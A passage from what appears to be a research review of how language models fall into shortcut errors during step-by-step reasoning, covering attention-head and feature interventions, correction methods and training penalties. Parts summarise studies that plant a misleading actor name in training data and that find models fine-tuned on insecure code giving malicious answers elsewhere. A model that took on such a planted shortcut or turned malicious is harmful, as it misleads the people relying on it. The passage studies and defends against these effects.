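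Forcing an answer partway through a run shows which answer the model has reached so far, while sampling continuations shows whether it could still reach another. A run can settle on a wrong answer 20% of the way through and still be able to recover until 70%.

When an agent searches for information between reasoning steps, early agreement between its runs may come from the text it retrieves. Mehta and Datta (2026), in *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, ran an agent based on Llama 3.1 70B ten times on each of 100 questions. When the agent's activations at the fourth step were more similar across runs, the number of steps it took varied less (correlation −0.35). The similarity of the retrieved text was a better predictor (−0.63). Once Mehta and Datta controlled for this text, the correlation with activations was 0.09 and no longer reliable.

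Stable behaviour was also a poor indicator of correctness. The activations were about as similar across runs on questions that the agent consistently got wrong as on those it usually got right. The agent answered 64 of the questions correctly in all ten runs and 23 in none, so the question largely determined the outcome. Prompting the agent to commit to a strategy made its runs more alike than a neutral prompt of the same length did, but not more accurate.

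### Evidence on the error gap

Across mixed sets of problems, runs with early warning signs fail more often, but these observations do not show that the early steps cause all of the extra failures. When runs on the same problem are compared, the early signal ranges from undetectable in most of Bulut's data to moderate on Kirin's logic task, where it mostly identifies hasty answers. A real gap on the same problem is therefore plausible, but probably much smaller than the pooled figures suggest.

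None of the studies reviewed here labels shortcut features in the early steps of natural runs and relates them to the outcome. The studies label errors, contradictions, uncertainty or the final result, and an early error may not come from a shortcut. The difference in error rates between runs with and without shortcuts therefore remains unmeasured for natural shortcuts, as opposed to planted ones or those in artificial tasks.

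The data for such a study already exist. Annotators could mark shortcuts in the first steps of the 5,632 runs on the 22 problems in Bulut's within-problem test, without seeing the answers. About 39% of these runs failed. If a shortcut appeared early in 10% of runs on each problem, the sample would usually be large enough to detect a difference of about 6 percentage points in failure rate between runs with and without it. Labels based on the text would miss shortcuts the model doesn't write down, while labels based on activations would depend on the disputed assumption that sparse-autoencoder features match real concepts. Even a clear difference wouldn't show that the shortcut caused the errors, because one random choice early in a run could lead to both.

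## Interventions on a model while it reasons

Researchers can test whether a component causes an error by suppressing that component partway through a run, as suggested earlier for the problem about Ann's pens, while keeping the problem and the steps so far the same. An intervention that repairs the answer is also a possible correction, as changing the decoding order was for the addition models. But correcting errors in ordinary use is harder than testing a cause. In an experiment, the researcher usually knows which runs are wrong and where the error is. A correction method has to detect and locate errors during the run, without spoiling runs that are going well. It can also work for reasons unrelated to the theory behind it, for example by making the model check its work more often. A failed intervention doesn't rule out a component as a cause, since other components may take over its role.

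### Attention heads and actors' names

The clearest link between a model component and a shortcut comes from a one-step task. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) trained the small language model GPT-2 to label film reviews as positive or negative. They planted one actor's name in some of the positive training reviews and another's in some of the negative ones. Planting names in about 0.3% of the reviews was enough to create a shortcut. The model correctly labelled 84% of positive reviews when they kept their original names, but only 54% when they contained the name planted in the negative reviews.

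To find the components responsible, the researchers ran each review twice, once with the planted name and once with a random name of the same length. They then copied the activations of one component at a time from the second run into the first and measured how much the model's preference between the labels changed. Three attention heads in the last layers accounted for most of the direct effect. These heads read information that earlier parts of the network, mainly the first layer, had attached to the name. Copying only this pathway's activations from the planted-name run into the random-name run reproduced 11 points of the 19.5-percentage-point drop that the planted name caused on positive reviews.

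GPT-2 reads from left to right, so its hidden state at the actor's name contains no information about the words that follow. The heads could still extract a label from that state, which is why Eshuijs and colleagues describe the model as deciding before it has processed the whole review. They mean early in the text. The heads act late in the network, while the model produces its one-word answer, so the study has no early and late reasoning steps to compare.

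Switching off the heads removed most of the shortcut.

| Reviews | Name in the review | Accuracy with heads on | Accuracy with heads off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Original | 82.5% | 82.2% |
| Positive | Misleading | 62.9% | 81.4% |
| Positive | Helpful | 97.7% | 89.4% |
| Negative | Original | 72.5% | 73.1% |
| Negative | Misleading | 31.6% | 61.8% |
| Negative | Helpful | 88.7% | 74.8% |

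The average drop in accuracy from a misleading name shrank from 30 points to 6, while accuracy on ordinary reviews hardly changed. The model also lost the benefit of helpful names, as expected if the heads carry the shortcut. A misleading name still lowered accuracy by 11 points on negative reviews, so some of its influence does not pass through these heads. Eshuijs and colleagues warn that later heads can compensate for missing ones. The result is convincing because the researchers planted the cue and knew when it misled the model, but that information is not available for natural shortcuts.

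### Competing heads in long chains

In *Scaling Reasoning Hop Exposes Weaknesses*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) studied attention heads in models that write out their reasoning. They used seven tasks, such as multiplication and object counting, in which a problem can take more steps without requiring a new skill. Models do worse as the number of steps grows, and most of the additional errors are of a few types. In a puzzle that tracks a state through 50 actions by named people, 78.6% of one model's errors came from recalling the wrong name.

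At the tokens where such errors occurred, the right answer was usually still present in the network. The heads that write the answer into the hidden state were largely the same in right and wrong predictions. In two of these heads, the wrong token had an average rank of 2.5 and the right one 4.3. The heads that process information earlier in the network were almost entirely different for right and wrong predictions. On the name puzzle, switching off any one of four heads that supported wrong predictions raised the average probability of the right token by about 0.6. The corrected predictions relied on nearly the same heads as predictions that were right from the start.

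A model can make a mistake it is able to avoid because a correct line of reasoning and a wrong one compete, and certain heads strengthen the wrong one. Li and colleagues suggest that these heads may respond to local patterns and so produce shortcuts. That is plausible, but they didn't plant a cue or show that the heads respond to one.

They turned the finding into a method called Test-time Correction of Reasoning:

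1. For each model, the researchers choose 8 to 10 heads that contribute to several types of error.
2. They train a small language model to predict, from the text so far, which of these heads to switch off.
3. During a run, the method measures how widely the main model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. It intervenes only when this uncertainty exceeds a fixed threshold.
4. It switches off each of the three most promising heads in turn, gets a token each time, and takes a majority vote.
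5. The run continues from the chosen token with all the heads switched on again.

The table shows average accuracy over the seven tasks. In the last column, the researchers told the method exactly where the errors were.

| Model | Unmodified | With correction | With known error positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.7% | 48.5% | 61.3% |
| Phi-3 | 32.2% | 37.1% | 41.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 37.5% | 43.9% | 49.3% |
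| Qwen3-8B | 80.5% | 82.1% | 86.1% |

The trained selector did better than a random choice of head. Forbidding the model's first choice of token and sampling another barely helped on the name puzzle and hurt performance on two other tasks. The gains therefore depend on which head the method switches off. The selector was trained on data from five tasks. On the other two, accuracy also rose in seven of eight comparisons, though each used only about 100 problems.

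For Qwen2.5-7B, the method achieved about a third of the gain possible with known error positions, so finding the error was a bigger obstacle than repairing it. But Llama 3 8B solved none of the multiplication problems even with known positions, presumably because it had no correct calculation for the method to restore. Li and colleagues didn't compare repairs at early and late steps, so their results don't show whether early errors are easier to fix.

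### Editing a single feature

A head usually does several jobs, so researchers have also tried to edit single features. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues, 2025) describes one such attempt.

 

Circuit-based Reasoning Verification first replaces parts of Llama 3.1 8B with transcoders. A transcoder, which is related to the sparse autoencoder, imitates a block of the network using a few active features. For each written step, the method then builds an attribution graph, which links the input tokens, the active features and the output by how strongly each influences the next. A classifier uses statistics about the graph, such as the number of active features, to predict whether the step is correct.

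| Task | AUROC of the graph classifier | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| True-or-false expressions | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| Arithmetic expressions | 0.92 | 0.76 |
| GSM8K | 0.70 | 0.63 |

The graphs contain information about errors, but the signs of an error differ between tasks. A classifier trained on arithmetic scored only 0.57 on GSM8K, and one trained on true-or-false expressions scored 0.44, which is worse than guessing. Even the classifier trained on GSM8K would be a poor trigger for corrections, because to catch 95% of the wrong steps it would also have to flag 80% of the correct ones.

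The graphs were more useful for finding features to edit. In one example, the model had to evaluate 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7). It correctly wrote 5 + 9 = 14, but then multiplied 7 by 14 and ended with 105 instead of 147. The classifier flagged the multiplication, and the graph showed an unusually active feature in the last layer that was associated with multiplication. When Zhao and colleagues set this feature to zero and let the model continue, it wrote 14 + 7 = 21 and then 7 × 21 = 147.

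This is close to the experiment imagined for Ann's pens. The model chose the wrong operation at one step, and suppressing one feature changed that choice and the final answer. The researchers also repaired another error by strengthening a feature that was too weak. But they present these cases as a proof of concept and give no success rate. The suppressed feature is in the last layer, very close to the output, so setting it to zero may do little more than stop the model from writing a multiplication. The edit shows that the choice of operation determined the answer, but it doesn't explain why the model multiplied too soon.

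### What a feature responds to

Even a feature with a clear label may respond to something other than what the label describes. Researchers often look for "reasoning features" by comparing how active each sparse-autoencoder feature is on step-by-step reasoning and on ordinary text. In *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested the top 100 features that this comparison selects in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. For each feature, they inserted a few of the words that activate it most strongly into ordinary text.

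Depending on the combination, between 45% and 90% of the features became more active, though these figures include small effects. In the main results, the share with a large effect ranged from 23% to 66%. The researchers also tried several ways of inserting the words and counted the strongest response, which makes a positive result more likely.

Ma and colleagues then examined 248 of the features that had not responded to inserted words. A language model generated a hypothesis about what each feature detected, then tested it with two kinds of counterexample. One was ordinary text that should activate the feature, such as a complaint about a noisy coffee machine that began with "Okay". The other was real reasoning, reworded so that the feature no longer activated. None of the 248 qualified as a genuine reasoning feature, but the standard was strict, and a feature could fail because it responded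 to style as well as reasoning. Ma and colleagues also note that reasoning could depend on many features together, which their tests would not detect.

Their explanation is that sparse autoencoders favour simple, stable signals. Suppose the activations on reasoning text have the form

h = av + bg

where v is the direction of a stock word such as "wait", g is everything that varies from one piece of reasoning to the next, and a and b are their strengths. The variation in g spreads over many directions, each with a small value. Training penalises feature activity, so it pays to keep the one strong signal and drop the many weak ones. In this simplified model, the retained part of g shrinks exponentially as the number of directions grows.

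A feature can respond to superficial words and still affect the model's answers. When the researchers strengthened three of the selected features in Gemma 3 12B, accuracy on GPQA fell from 37.9% to 13.6% for one feature, 20.2% for another and 33.3% for the third. They describe the changes as minimal or slightly harmful, but a loss of 24 points is large. That loss shows that the feature influences the output when strengthened enough, but not that it normally helps the model reason.

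A keyword shortcut needs an input such as a feature that fires on "more" in any text, so sensitivity to single words is not a flaw in itself. But a model that solves the pens problem correctly also has to read that word, so the feature would be active in right and wrong runs. If researchers counted it as early firing, almost every run would qualify, leaving no comparison group. The multiplication feature is also not a shortcut in itself, because the model needed it one step later.

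Calling a feature a shortcut is a claim about how the model uses it. The feature should respond to the cue even when the cue misleads, and suppressing it should change the model's choice without damaging performance elsewhere. The heads that read actors' names nearly meet this standard. The evidence for the multiplication feature shows only a change in one choice.

### Information flow between steps

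A model can also fail because it stops using information it already has. In *Reasoning Fails Where Step Flow Breaks*, Xu, Pan and colleagues (2026) used a method called Step-Saliency to measure how much each step depends on earlier ones. For each pair of tokens, they multiplied the attention from the later token to the earlier one by the sensitivity of the model's prediction to that attention. They then averaged these scores over whole steps to map which steps influence which.

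The maps of wrong runs showed two patterns, which Xu and colleagues call shallow lock-in and deep decay. In shallow lock-in, most influence in the early layers came from the current step and its neighbours, and little came from the question or the first steps. In deep decay, the final answer section in the late layers depended mostly on itself and the last few steps. "Shallow" refers to layers, and neither pattern means that an early error has become permanent.

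If anything, the patterns suggest that wrong runs use their first steps too little. That fits poorly with the idea that an early step dominates everything after it, but it could still leave a shortcut error uncorrected, because a model that no longer uses the question can't check that Ann has more pens than Bob.

The correction, StepFlow, changes the network during the run in two ways. In the first quarter of the layers, it guarantees a minimum share of attention for earlier material, such as the question while the model is reasoning. In the last quarter, it adds a small trace of each step to the beginning of the next:

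h′ = h + αm

Here h is the hidden state at the first token of the new step, m is an average of internal vectors from the previous step, and α is a small constant.

StepFlow raised accuracy in every model tested, but by very different amounts. With the 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, accuracy rose from 54.9% to 66.7% on the 2025 AIME problems, but only from 72.6% to 74.5% on the 2024 problems. Each set has 30 problems, so a few problems could account for much of the difference. StepFlow averaged 70.6% over both years with about 35% more computation. Letting the model write for longer with the same amount of computation gave 65.0%, and a majority vote over eight runs gave 70.2%.

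The errors StepFlow repaired fit the diagnosis. In 60 AIME cases where it succeeded and the unmodified model failed, 38% of the original errors came from forgetting a premise and 34% from failing to carry a calculation forward. Errors of understanding were much rarer. StepFlow's two parts raised the accuracy of gpt-oss-20B on the 2025 problems by 2.5 and 2.0 points separately, and by 7.2 points together.

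Xu and colleagues still call the causal link suggestive, which seems right. StepFlow changes attention and hidden states throughout the run, so its success doesn't show that the patterns on the maps caused the errors. Shifting the same amount of attention to randomly chosen text would be a stronger test.

### Replacing a few tokens

Instead of changing a model's internal state, researchers can change what it writes. Shen, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens*, compared a small base model, which has had no special training in reasoning, with a larger reasoning model. As the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model wrote its solutions, they measured at each token how strongly the 8-billion-parameter reasoning model disagreed:

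s = −Σ p_b(y) log p_r(y)

The sum runs over all possible next tokens y, and p_b and p_r are the probabilities from the base model and the reasoning model. The score is high when tokens that are likely under the base model are unlikely under the reasoning model.

About 8% of the tokens accounted for most of the notable disagreement. The strongest disagreements were most common about 5% of the way through a run, and by 20% they were almost evenly spread. This is some of the best evidence that early choices matter, but measuring position as a share of the run may exaggerate the early concentration, as it may for failure onsets. In one published example, the base model falls into an endless loop of repeated text.

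The disagreements also tended to occur where the base model was uncertain. This overlap follows partly from the definition of s, which adds the base model's uncertainty to a measure of how far the two models differ.

Shen and colleagues tested whether these tokens matter by letting the reasoning model write a single token wherever disagreement rose sharply, then returning control to the base model. The table gives averages over six sets of mathematics problems.

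| Source of tokens | Accuracy | Solved at least once in 8 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Base model only | 13.0% | 36.0% |
| 25% from the larger model, at random positions | 26.4% | 55.2% |
| 25% from the larger model, at the start | 25.7% | 58.4% |
| 4% from the larger model, at high disagreement | 29.1% | 61.4% |
| 13% from the larger model, at high disagreement | 52.4% | 80.0% |
| 8% from the larger model, where the base model was uncertain | 65.8% | 87.2% |
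| Reasoning model of the same size as the base | 43.4% | 64.1% |
| Larger reasoning model only | 78.1% | 87.3% |

When a problem counted as solved after at least one success in eight attempts, replacing 4% of the tokens closed 91% of the gap between the base model and the reasoning model of the same size. Measured by ordinary accuracy, it closed 53%. Llama models, a different family, needed more replacements. With them, replacing 3% of the tokens closed 21% of the gap in problems solved at least once, and replacing 20% closed 91%.

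A long opening written by the larger model helped about as much as the same share of tokens at random positions, and less than a few well-chosen tokens. A good beginning is therefore not enough for a model that can't continue it. Von Recum and colleagues found the same when a small model took over from a strong one. Some early tokens may still be decisive, but not simply because they are early. To compare early and late choices fairly, the researchers would have to replace only the early disagreements in one condition and only the late ones in another.

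Using the base model's uncertainty as the trigger was simpler than using disagreement, worked better, and used fewer tokens. This weakens the case that disagreement is the best guide to where reasoning fails. It also makes the method more practical, because the larger model no longer has to check every token.

Some of the gains come from new tokens that help the model recover from an early mistake rather than avoid it. About a third of the replaced tokens that the researchers could classify were planning words, a broad group that includes "so", "but" and "wait". In a problem about football scores, the larger model inserted words that made the base model reread an ambiguous sentence. In the two-state model, such a token raises the recovery rate r instead of lowering the error rate e.

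### When an intervention does harm

Any correction during a run risks spoiling a run that would have succeeded. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, examined this risk in agents, which solve tasks through a series of actions such as searches. They trained a small critic to predict whether an agent would fail. When the predicted chance of failure was high, the system either undid the last action and let the agent try again or added a warning to the agent's context. It could intervene up to three times in a run of at most 15 actions.

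The critic had an AUROC of 0.94 on new tasks, but the agents often performed worse with it. The table covers HotPotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, and ALFWorld, a simulation of household chores.

| Benchmark | Agent | Success without intervention | Range with intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA | Qwen3-8B | 57.0% | 49.7–54.7% |
| HotPotQA | GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 66.7–70.3% |
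| HotPotQA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 34.7–38.5% |
| ALFWorld | Qwen3-8B | 5.8% | 6.9–8.6% |
| ALFWorld | GLM-4.7 | 14.7% | 13.4–15.8% |
| ALFWorld | MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1% | 15.3–16.6% |

On a third benchmark, GAIA, every form of intervention lowered the success of all three agents.

The AUROC does little to rule out such results. There were only 21 new tasks, and the critic could score well by separating hard tasks from easy ones, a problem that also affects probes for future errors. Even a critic that identifies failing runs can't predict how the agent will react to an interruption.

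Whether intervention helps depends on how many failures it repairs and how many successes it breaks. Let p be the share of runs that would fail without it. Let c be the chance that intervention rescues a run that would have failed, and b the chance that it breaks one that would have succeeded. Then

change in success rate = pc − (1 − p)b

The change is positive when pc is greater than b − pb, which means that

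p > b/(b + c)

In a trial on 50 ALFWorld tasks, Qwen3-8B failed about 89% of the time, and intervention turned about 12% of failures into successes and about 56% of successes into failures. At those rates, intervention should help when the failure rate is above 0.56/(0.56 + 0.12), or 82%, as it was here. The expected gain was 0.89 × 0.12 − 0.11 × 0.56, or about 4.5 percentage points. In the full test of 202 tasks, the best method gained 2.8 points. The predicted direction was correct, but the 56% estimate came from very few successful runs.

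With MiniMax-M2.1, by contrast, intervention broke about seven successful runs for each failure it repaired. The model failed on 36% of its HotPotQA runs, which implies that intervention would break even only at a failure rate of about 80%.

The rates b and c also include changes that happen by chance. An agent may fail on a second attempt at a task it has just solved, even without an interruption. The formula still gives the right net change for the runs it describes, but b overstates the damage the interruption does, and c overstates the repairs it makes.

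Nearly all the harm, and all of it on HotPotQA, came from interventions at steps 0 and 1, the agent's first two actions, in runs that would otherwise have succeeded. In a typical case, the system undid a correct first answer, which led the agent to switch to an unnecessary search. The search triggered further interventions until none were left, and the agent often failed to recover.

Vasudev and colleagues therefore recommend leaving the first two steps alone. With Qwen3-8B on HotPotQA, a rule that allowed intervention only after step 5 gave 53% success, about the same as the critic's 51% to 54% at two settings and below the 57% without intervention. Agents can finish easy questions in one or two actions, so many of the interventions may have happened at those steps anyway. Showing that early interventions are especially harmful would require comparing the rate of harm per intervention at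 different steps. An agent's action can also contain a whole chain of reasoning, so step 0 is not the same as the first sentence of a solution.

Even with a perfect critic, intervening only in runs that were going to fail, this method would have raised success on HotPotQA by only 4.0 to 7.7 points. Running each task twice and always choosing the better result would have added 6.7 to 11 points. Choosing between runs can't damage a good run, which is also an advantage of generating many first steps and continuing only the best.

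The same calculation shows why replacing tokens worked so much better. Of the 400 mathematics problems in Shen and colleagues' test, the base model solved 188 at least once in eight attempts and failed on 212. With 13% of its tokens replaced, it solved 152 of the problems it had failed and failed 3 of those it had solved. That makes c about 72% and b about 1.6%, so the method would give a net benefit at any failure rate above roughly 2%. Counting a problem as solved after one success in eight hides some of the damage to single runs, but the contrast with the agents is still very large. The larger model supplied a better next token, while the critic could only signal to the agent that something was probably wrong.

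## Training methods meant to prevent early shortcuts

Correcting a model during a run requires detecting the error as it happens, and can spoil a run that was going well. Training could avoid both problems by making the model less likely to follow the shortcut. Early-step regularisation would do this by penalising reliance on suspect features, most heavily in the first steps. A causal constraint would require a step to stay the same when only an irrelevant feature of the problem changes. No published study seems to test either idea specifically on the first steps, but several test related methods.

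### Early-step regularisation

Training normally adjusts a model to reduce a loss, a number that measures how badly it does on the training examples. Early-step regularisation adds a penalty for each step:

total loss = task loss + λ(w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + … + w_T R_T)

Here R_t measures how strongly the model relies on suspect features in step t, for example the sum of their squared strengths. The weights w_t fall as the run proceeds, and λ sets the overall size of the penalty. An even penalty gives every step the same weight.

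In the problem about Ann's pens, the word "more" might activate the suspect feature, which then pushes the model towards addition. Suppose the feature's strength is 0.8 both in step 1, where the model wrongly adds, and in step 2, where addition is correct because the question asks for the total. R is then 0.64 in both steps. With even weights, the penalty is also 0.64 in each step. With weights of 1.5, 1 and 0.5, the penalty rises to 0.96 in step 1 but stays at 0.64 in step 2, so early weighting penalizes the shortcut more without increasing the penalty on the addition that the model needs later.

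This works only because the problem needs subtraction first. If Ann has 12 pens and Bob has 5 more than Ann, the first step should be addition, so early weighting penalises the right step most. Penalising any response to the word "more" would be no better, since the model has to read that word to solve either problem.

In the two-state model, the benefit of weighting early steps more heavily depends on the recovery rate. In the earlier example, the first of 10 steps goes wrong five times as often as each of the others. If the recovery rate is 0.05, halving the first step's error rate lowers the final error rate by 2.6 percentage points, while halving the last step's lowers it by 1 point. If the recovery rate is 0.30, halving the first step's error rate lowers the final rate by less than 0.2 points, while halving the last step's still lowers it by 1 point. A model that usually recovers from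 early errors would therefore benefit more from a penalty on late steps.

### Causal constraints

A causal constraint needs pairs of problems, x and x′, that differ only in a feature that should not affect the answer. For every step t, it requires

P(step t | x, earlier steps) = P(step t | x′, earlier steps)

Exact equality is impractical, so training would add a penalty for the difference:

total loss = task loss + μ(D₁ + D₂ + … + D_T)

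D_t is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions. It is zero when they are identical and grows as they become more different. As before, μ sets the size of the penalty.

For the pens problem, x could be "Ann has 12 pens, 5 more than Bob" and x′ "Ann has 12 pens, and Bob has 5 fewer than Ann". Both mean that Bob has 7. If the model starts with 12 + 5 in 40% of runs on x and 5% of runs on x′, and with 12 − 5 otherwise, D₁ is about 0.56. The divergence falls to zero if the model adds equally often in both versions, whether that is 5% or 40% of the time, so the constraint only makes the model consistent, and only the task loss trains it to start with the correct step.

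Whoever builds the pairs also has to know which changes to a problem don't change the answer. Simply replacing "more" with "fewer" in the original sentence would give Bob 17 pens, so a model would have to ignore the comparison to satisfy the constraint on that pair.

The constraint acts mostly at the step where the cue takes effect. Once the model has written that Bob has 17 pens, it may continue to 29 under either wording, in which case D₂ and D₃ are zero. In the two-state model, the constraint lowers the error rate e at the step the cue affects but doesn't directly raise the recovery rate r.

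### An experiment nobody seems to have done

No study appears to have compared a model trained with heavier penalties on early steps to one trained with the same penalty on every step. Early-step regularisation is therefore untested, though it sounds plausible.

A fair test would train copies of the same model with no penalty, an even penalty, an early-weighted penalty and a late-weighted one. The three penalties should have the same total weight, because otherwise the early-weighted one might work better only because it is stronger. Another copy should receive an early-weighted penalty on randomly chosen features, to check whether an early penalty helps regardless of which features it targets.

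The test problems should place the misleading cue at different steps. They should also include problems where following the cue is correct, to detect a model that has learned to do the opposite of what the cue suggests. Besides final accuracy, researchers would measure the error rate at each step and how often the model recovers from an inserted error. Distinguishing a final error rate of 12% from one of 15% would take about 2,000 problems per condition, and each condition would need several training runs.

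Kim and No's addition models would be an easy place to start, because the misleading rule is known exactly. One of the training methods Kim and No tested also made early shortcuts much more common, which leaves plenty of room for improvement.

### When a penalty removes useful features

Penalties on features have been used for longer in models that answer in one step. In *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?*, Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo (2025) studied these penalties in linear models, which multiply each feature by a weight and add up the results. They divided the features into known causes of the answer, unknown causes, and shortcuts. Nobody can tell the unknown causes from the shortcuts in advance, so an ordinary penalty applies to both.

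Suppose the answer equals an unknown cause U, and a shortcut S is almost a perfect copy of U in the training data. If a model relies only on U, with a weight of 1, the L2 penalty (the sum of squared weights) is 1² = 1. If the model divides the weight equally between U and S, the penalty is only 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, so it pushes half of the weight onto the shortcut. The L1 penalty (the sum of absolute weights) is 1 in both cases, so it does not favor the real cause either.

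Hong and colleagues state a theorem that L2 never increases the weight on a shortcut, but this example and their own experiment both contradict it. In the experiment, L1, L2 and their combination, EYE, all increased the model's reliance on the shortcut when it was correlated with the unknown causes. The penalties worked only when the shortcut was correlated with the known causes alone, because they did not apply to those causes and the model could shift its weight to them.

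Causal-effect regularisation did better. It divides each feature's penalty by an estimate of the feature's causal effect on the answer, and it removed the shortcut in all three synthetic datasets. But the researchers had set the estimate to 0.001 for the shortcut and 1 for every other feature, so the settings already identified which feature to suppress. In the example above, those settings would leave a weight of about 0.001 on S. With equal estimates for both features, the weight on S would return to 0.5.

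The results on real data were mixed. The shortcut most like a keyword cue was in MultiNLI, a dataset where a model judges whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. The researchers had made negation words a sign of contradiction. Penalties strong enough to reduce the model's reliance on this shortcut also lowered its accuracy. In a small neural network trained on the synthetic data, the penalties failed even in the case that had been easy for a linear model.

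Telling causes from shortcuts is probably harder in reasoning models. A sparse autoencoder may produce thousands of candidate features, and a feature can be useful in one step and misleading in another. Penalizing suspected shortcut features most heavily in the first steps doesn't solve this. If the model needs one of those features to understand the problem, this weighting does the most damage while the model is reading the problem.

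### Reducing the influence of training examples

Instead of penalising features, a developer can give less weight to the training examples that teach the shortcut. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Reasoning in Language Models*, call their version Shortcut-Aware Reasoning Training. It uses gradients, which describe how the model's weights would change to fit an example better. The method treats an example as suspect if its gradient has little in common with the gradient on a trusted validation set, or if most of the gradient comes from the answer and not from the reasoning before it:

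S = max(0, 0.3 − A) + max(0, R − 0.5)

A is the similarity to the validation gradient, and R is the share of the gradient that comes from answer tokens. The training example then gets a weight of e^(−3S). For example, if A = 0 and R = 0.7, S is 0.5 and the weight is 0.22. A second part of the method, gradient surgery, removes some components of the suspect gradients.

Cao and colleagues tested this on a model with 3.2 million parameters and three artificial tasks. In one, the model decides whether a + b is at least 10, and the shortcut is to check only whether a is at least 5. The table gives averages over the three tasks.

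| Training | Accuracy | Accuracy where the shortcut is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 68.8% | 19.4% |
| Lower weights only | 75.2% | 40.1% |
| Gradient surgery only | 73.5% | 40.5% |
| Both | 92.5% | 87.9% |

These gains are large, but the setup strongly favored the method. It used 500 validation examples that all followed the true rule, and none of the listed alternatives added those examples to the training data. The shortcut also seems to have set the labels for 70% of the training examples. For a = 7 and b = 1, most labels would then wrongly put the sum at 10 or more. Part of the gain may come from discounting wrong labels, whereas a textbook problem with a misleading keyword still has a correct answer.

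It is also puzzling that the surgery sometimes removes something helpful. It removes the component of a suspect gradient that lies along the validation gradient. When the two gradients point in opposite directions, that component is harmful. But the method also counts slightly positive similarities, up to 0.3, as suspect, and in those cases the component is helpful. The combination clearly worked in these tests, but the explanation for why it worked may be incomplete.

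If anything, the study tests the opposite of early weighting, since it treats learning from the final answer as suspect and the earlier reasoning as trustworthy. This approach suits a model that guesses the answer and ignores its reasoning, but it would not help with the pens problem, where the mistake is in the first line of the reasoning.

### Where in the network to apply a penalty

A penalty on internal features also has to apply to particular layers. In *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025) looked for the layers responsible for shortcuts in image classifiers. They trained two copies of a network side by side, one on clean images and one on images with a misleading cue, such as a background that matched the type of bird. They had some blocks of layers learn from one kind of data and the rest from the other to measure how much each part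 contributed to the extra errors.

No single block accounted for the whole shortcut, and the blocks that contributed most depended on the cue. In one small vision transformer, the second and third of six blocks contributed about 80% of the encoding of a watermark. When the cue was a correlation between hair colour and gender, the fifth block contributed 59%.

Training only the last layer on clean data, while the rest of the network learned from misleading images, removed between 67% and 88% of the extra errors across the main experiments. The earlier layers evidently still contained much of the information needed for the right answer, but the last layer had learned not to use it. This resembles the finding that when a language model writes a wrong token, the right one is often still present in the network.

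Tsoy and Konstantinov then asked whether a developer could use their measurements to choose which layers to treat differently. The measurements helped predict the effects of changing the learning rate of particular blocks or freezing most of the network, but not the effects of changing weight decay, which is essentially an L2 penalty on the weights. So knowing where a shortcut is in a network may not be enough to predict where a penalty will work. The study concerns layers in models that answer in one step, so it can't show which steps of a run need a penalty.

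### Breaking familiar associations

The method closest to a causal constraint changes the problems. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in LLMs via Causality-Aware Post-Training* (2025) splits a prediction into event estimation, which identifies the events in a problem, and event intervention, which breaks their familiar associations while keeping the reasoning structure. For example, a question about smoking and cancer could become one about two events with neutral names, so the model has to use the stated relations rather than what it learned about smoking.

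The tests used CLadder, a set of questions about cause and effect, and PrOntoQA, a set of artificial logic problems. Models with 3 billion parameters, trained on only 100 examples, outperformed larger ones on problems that differed from the training data. The developer has to know which parts of a problem can change without changing the answer, but doesn't need a list of spurious correlations. In the pens problem, the names and objects can change, but the word "more" can't because it is part of the relation between Ann and Bob. This method would therefore probably leave the keyword shortcut in place.

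### Blocking a direction during fine-tuning

Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller dataset, can teach a model a spurious pattern that runs through the whole dataset. A well-known example is a model trained to write insecure code that then gives malicious answers to unrelated questions. Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, propose a method called GRASP that looks for such a pattern without labels:

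1. Fine-tune the model normally.
2. In each part of the network that changed, find the strongest single direction of change. This consists of an input pattern v and an output pattern u.
3. Discard the fine-tuned model and start again, this time removing that direction from every update.

If g is the proposed update, the method replaces it with

g′ = g − ⟨g, uvᵀ⟩uvᵀ

where ⟨g, uvᵀ⟩ measures how much of the update lies in the blocked direction. The original model's features remain intact, and the method only stops fine-tuning from adding new reliance on that direction.

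| Training data | Unwanted effect | Ordinary fine-tuning | GRASP | Task score, ordinary | Task score, GRASP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | Malicious answers elsewhere | 4.0% | 0.0% | 93.9% | 92.3% |
| Bad medical advice | Malicious answers elsewhere | 2.7% | 0.5% | 2.28 of 5 | 2.28 of 5 |
| Right-leaning financial advice | Right-leaning political answers | 47.3% | 39.7% | 0.77 of 5 | 0.99 of 5 |

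In the financial case, GRASP improved on ordinary fine-tuning but not on the original model, which gave right-leaning answers 33.6% of the time and scored 1.69 for the content of its advice. In the other two cases, the task was to write insecure code or give subtly bad medical advice, so a high task score means that the model still did so.

Developers can use GRASP without knowing what the spurious feature is, but the method relies on strong assumptions. The feature must push the model in the same direction in every example, and more strongly than the task does. The task must also be varied enough to spread over many directions. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues consider it an advantage that their theorem gives no guarantee when these assumptions fail, but the procedure would still remove the strongest direction, which could be part of the task. They suggest that developers inspect the direction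 before blocking it.

A keyword shortcut, such as adding whenever a problem contains the word "more", fits GRASP's assumptions poorly because only some problems contain the word, and addition is correct in many of them. GRASP also can't remove a shortcut that the model learned before fine-tuning, and models probably learn most keyword shortcuts then.

### Correcting the scores of steps

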